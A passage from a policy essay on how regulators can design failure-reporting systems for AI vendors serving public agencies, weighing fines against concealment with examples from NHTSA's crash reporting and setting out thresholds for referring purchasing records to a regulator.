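A vendor has less reason to report a failure if the report leads to a fine. Suppose reporting a failure costs the vendor $20,000 in fines and lost sales, and inspectors find one in ten of the failures it hides. Hiding failures then saves the vendor money unless each one discovered costs it more than $200,000. If a promptly reported failure carried no fine and cost only $2,000 in staff time, a penalty of just over $20,000 for hiding it would make reporting cheaper.

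Better detection also discourages concealment. If customers filed their own entries and half the hidden failures came to light, the penalty in the harsher case would only have to exceed $40,000. Regulators should therefore punish concealment more heavily than failure and get their information from more than one party.

High penalties alone don't guarantee prompt reports. NHTSA can fine a company up to about $836,000 for a report that is 30 days late, yet it found that Tesla had filed numerous reports months after the crashes. Some of the delay may be technical. Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Companies can't report crashes they haven't noticed, but fining them for poor monitoring might make them look harder.

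Punishment can also make reports more guarded. NHTSA assumes that each crash report takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. A lawyer may make the report more accurate, but they are unlikely to encourage an engineer to speculate about the cause.

Yet a system meant only for learning can leave a known problem in place for years. In 2017 NTSB recommended that NHTSA require makers of automated vehicles to report miles driven as well as crashes. NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, and it closed this one in 2026 as "unacceptable action" after replacing it with newer ones that don't mention mileage. Avride's recall and the Italian utility's experience suggest that companies take a review of their work more seriously when it has consequences for them, though neither case isolates the effect of a penalty.

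Regulators could combine the two uses in several ways:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agency collects all reports and enforces the rules, as NHTSA does | It can act quickly on what it reads | Companies write defensively and redact |
| A separate body collects reports and removes names, as in aviation | People describe their own mistakes more freely | It can't direct an order at a named vendor |
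| The record's operator keeps routine entries and refers serious cases to a regulator | Most entries carry little legal risk | The operator may refer too little |

The third design seems best for AI vendors. A referral would let the regulator start an investigation, but the regulator would need to gather its own evidence before imposing a fine. NHTSA already does some of this. After reading Avride's crash reports, it watched the videos and sent the company a formal request for information. The regulator could also waive fines for a vendor that reported a failure within ten days and repaired it on time, unless the vendor had been reckless or had repeated the failure.

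Vendors would still fear referrals, so some underreporting would remain. The operator might also be too cautious about referring cases, particularly if vendors' fees paid for its work. It should publish its rules for referral and the number of cases it considered but did not refer, and the regulator should be able to inspect a random sample of those cases.

### When purchasing records should reach a regulator

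The threshold for a referral should depend on how much harm the failure could do and whether buyers can deal with it themselves.

| What the record shows | When to refer it |
|---|---|
| The system disclosed someone's case details, or caused an agency to stop a payment wrongly | Within five days, after one event |
| Five customers report the same kind of failure in a month, or three report it after the same model change | As soon as the reports reach that number |
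| A vendor leaves a serious fault unrepaired for 30 days at more than one customer | On the thirtieth day |
| A vendor altered logs or threatened a customer over an entry | When the operator has independent evidence |
| Ordinary error rates, grades and opinions | Only in totals, unless the regulator is already investigating |

A report of even one privacy breach should go straight to the regulator, because waiting for a second breach would mean another victim. A county can usually handle a slightly high error rate through its contract with the vendor, and a regulator that received every report of this kind would have too little time for the serious ones.

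Small vendors would need different thresholds. A company with six customers will rarely have five report the same failure in a month, even if its product is dangerous. The operator could refer a case when a third of a small vendor's customers report the same failure, with a minimum of two.

Counties also have reason to worry about referrals because the state department that inspects the vendor may fund and audit them too. An entry about wrong answers is evidence that the county misinformed its residents. If the department could use that entry to cut the county's funding, the county would have a strong reason not to file it. The department should therefore agree not to penalise a county on the basis of its own entry if the county reported promptly and corrected what harm it could. The department could still act on complaints from residents, who would lose their protection if filing an entry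 excused the county from everything in it.
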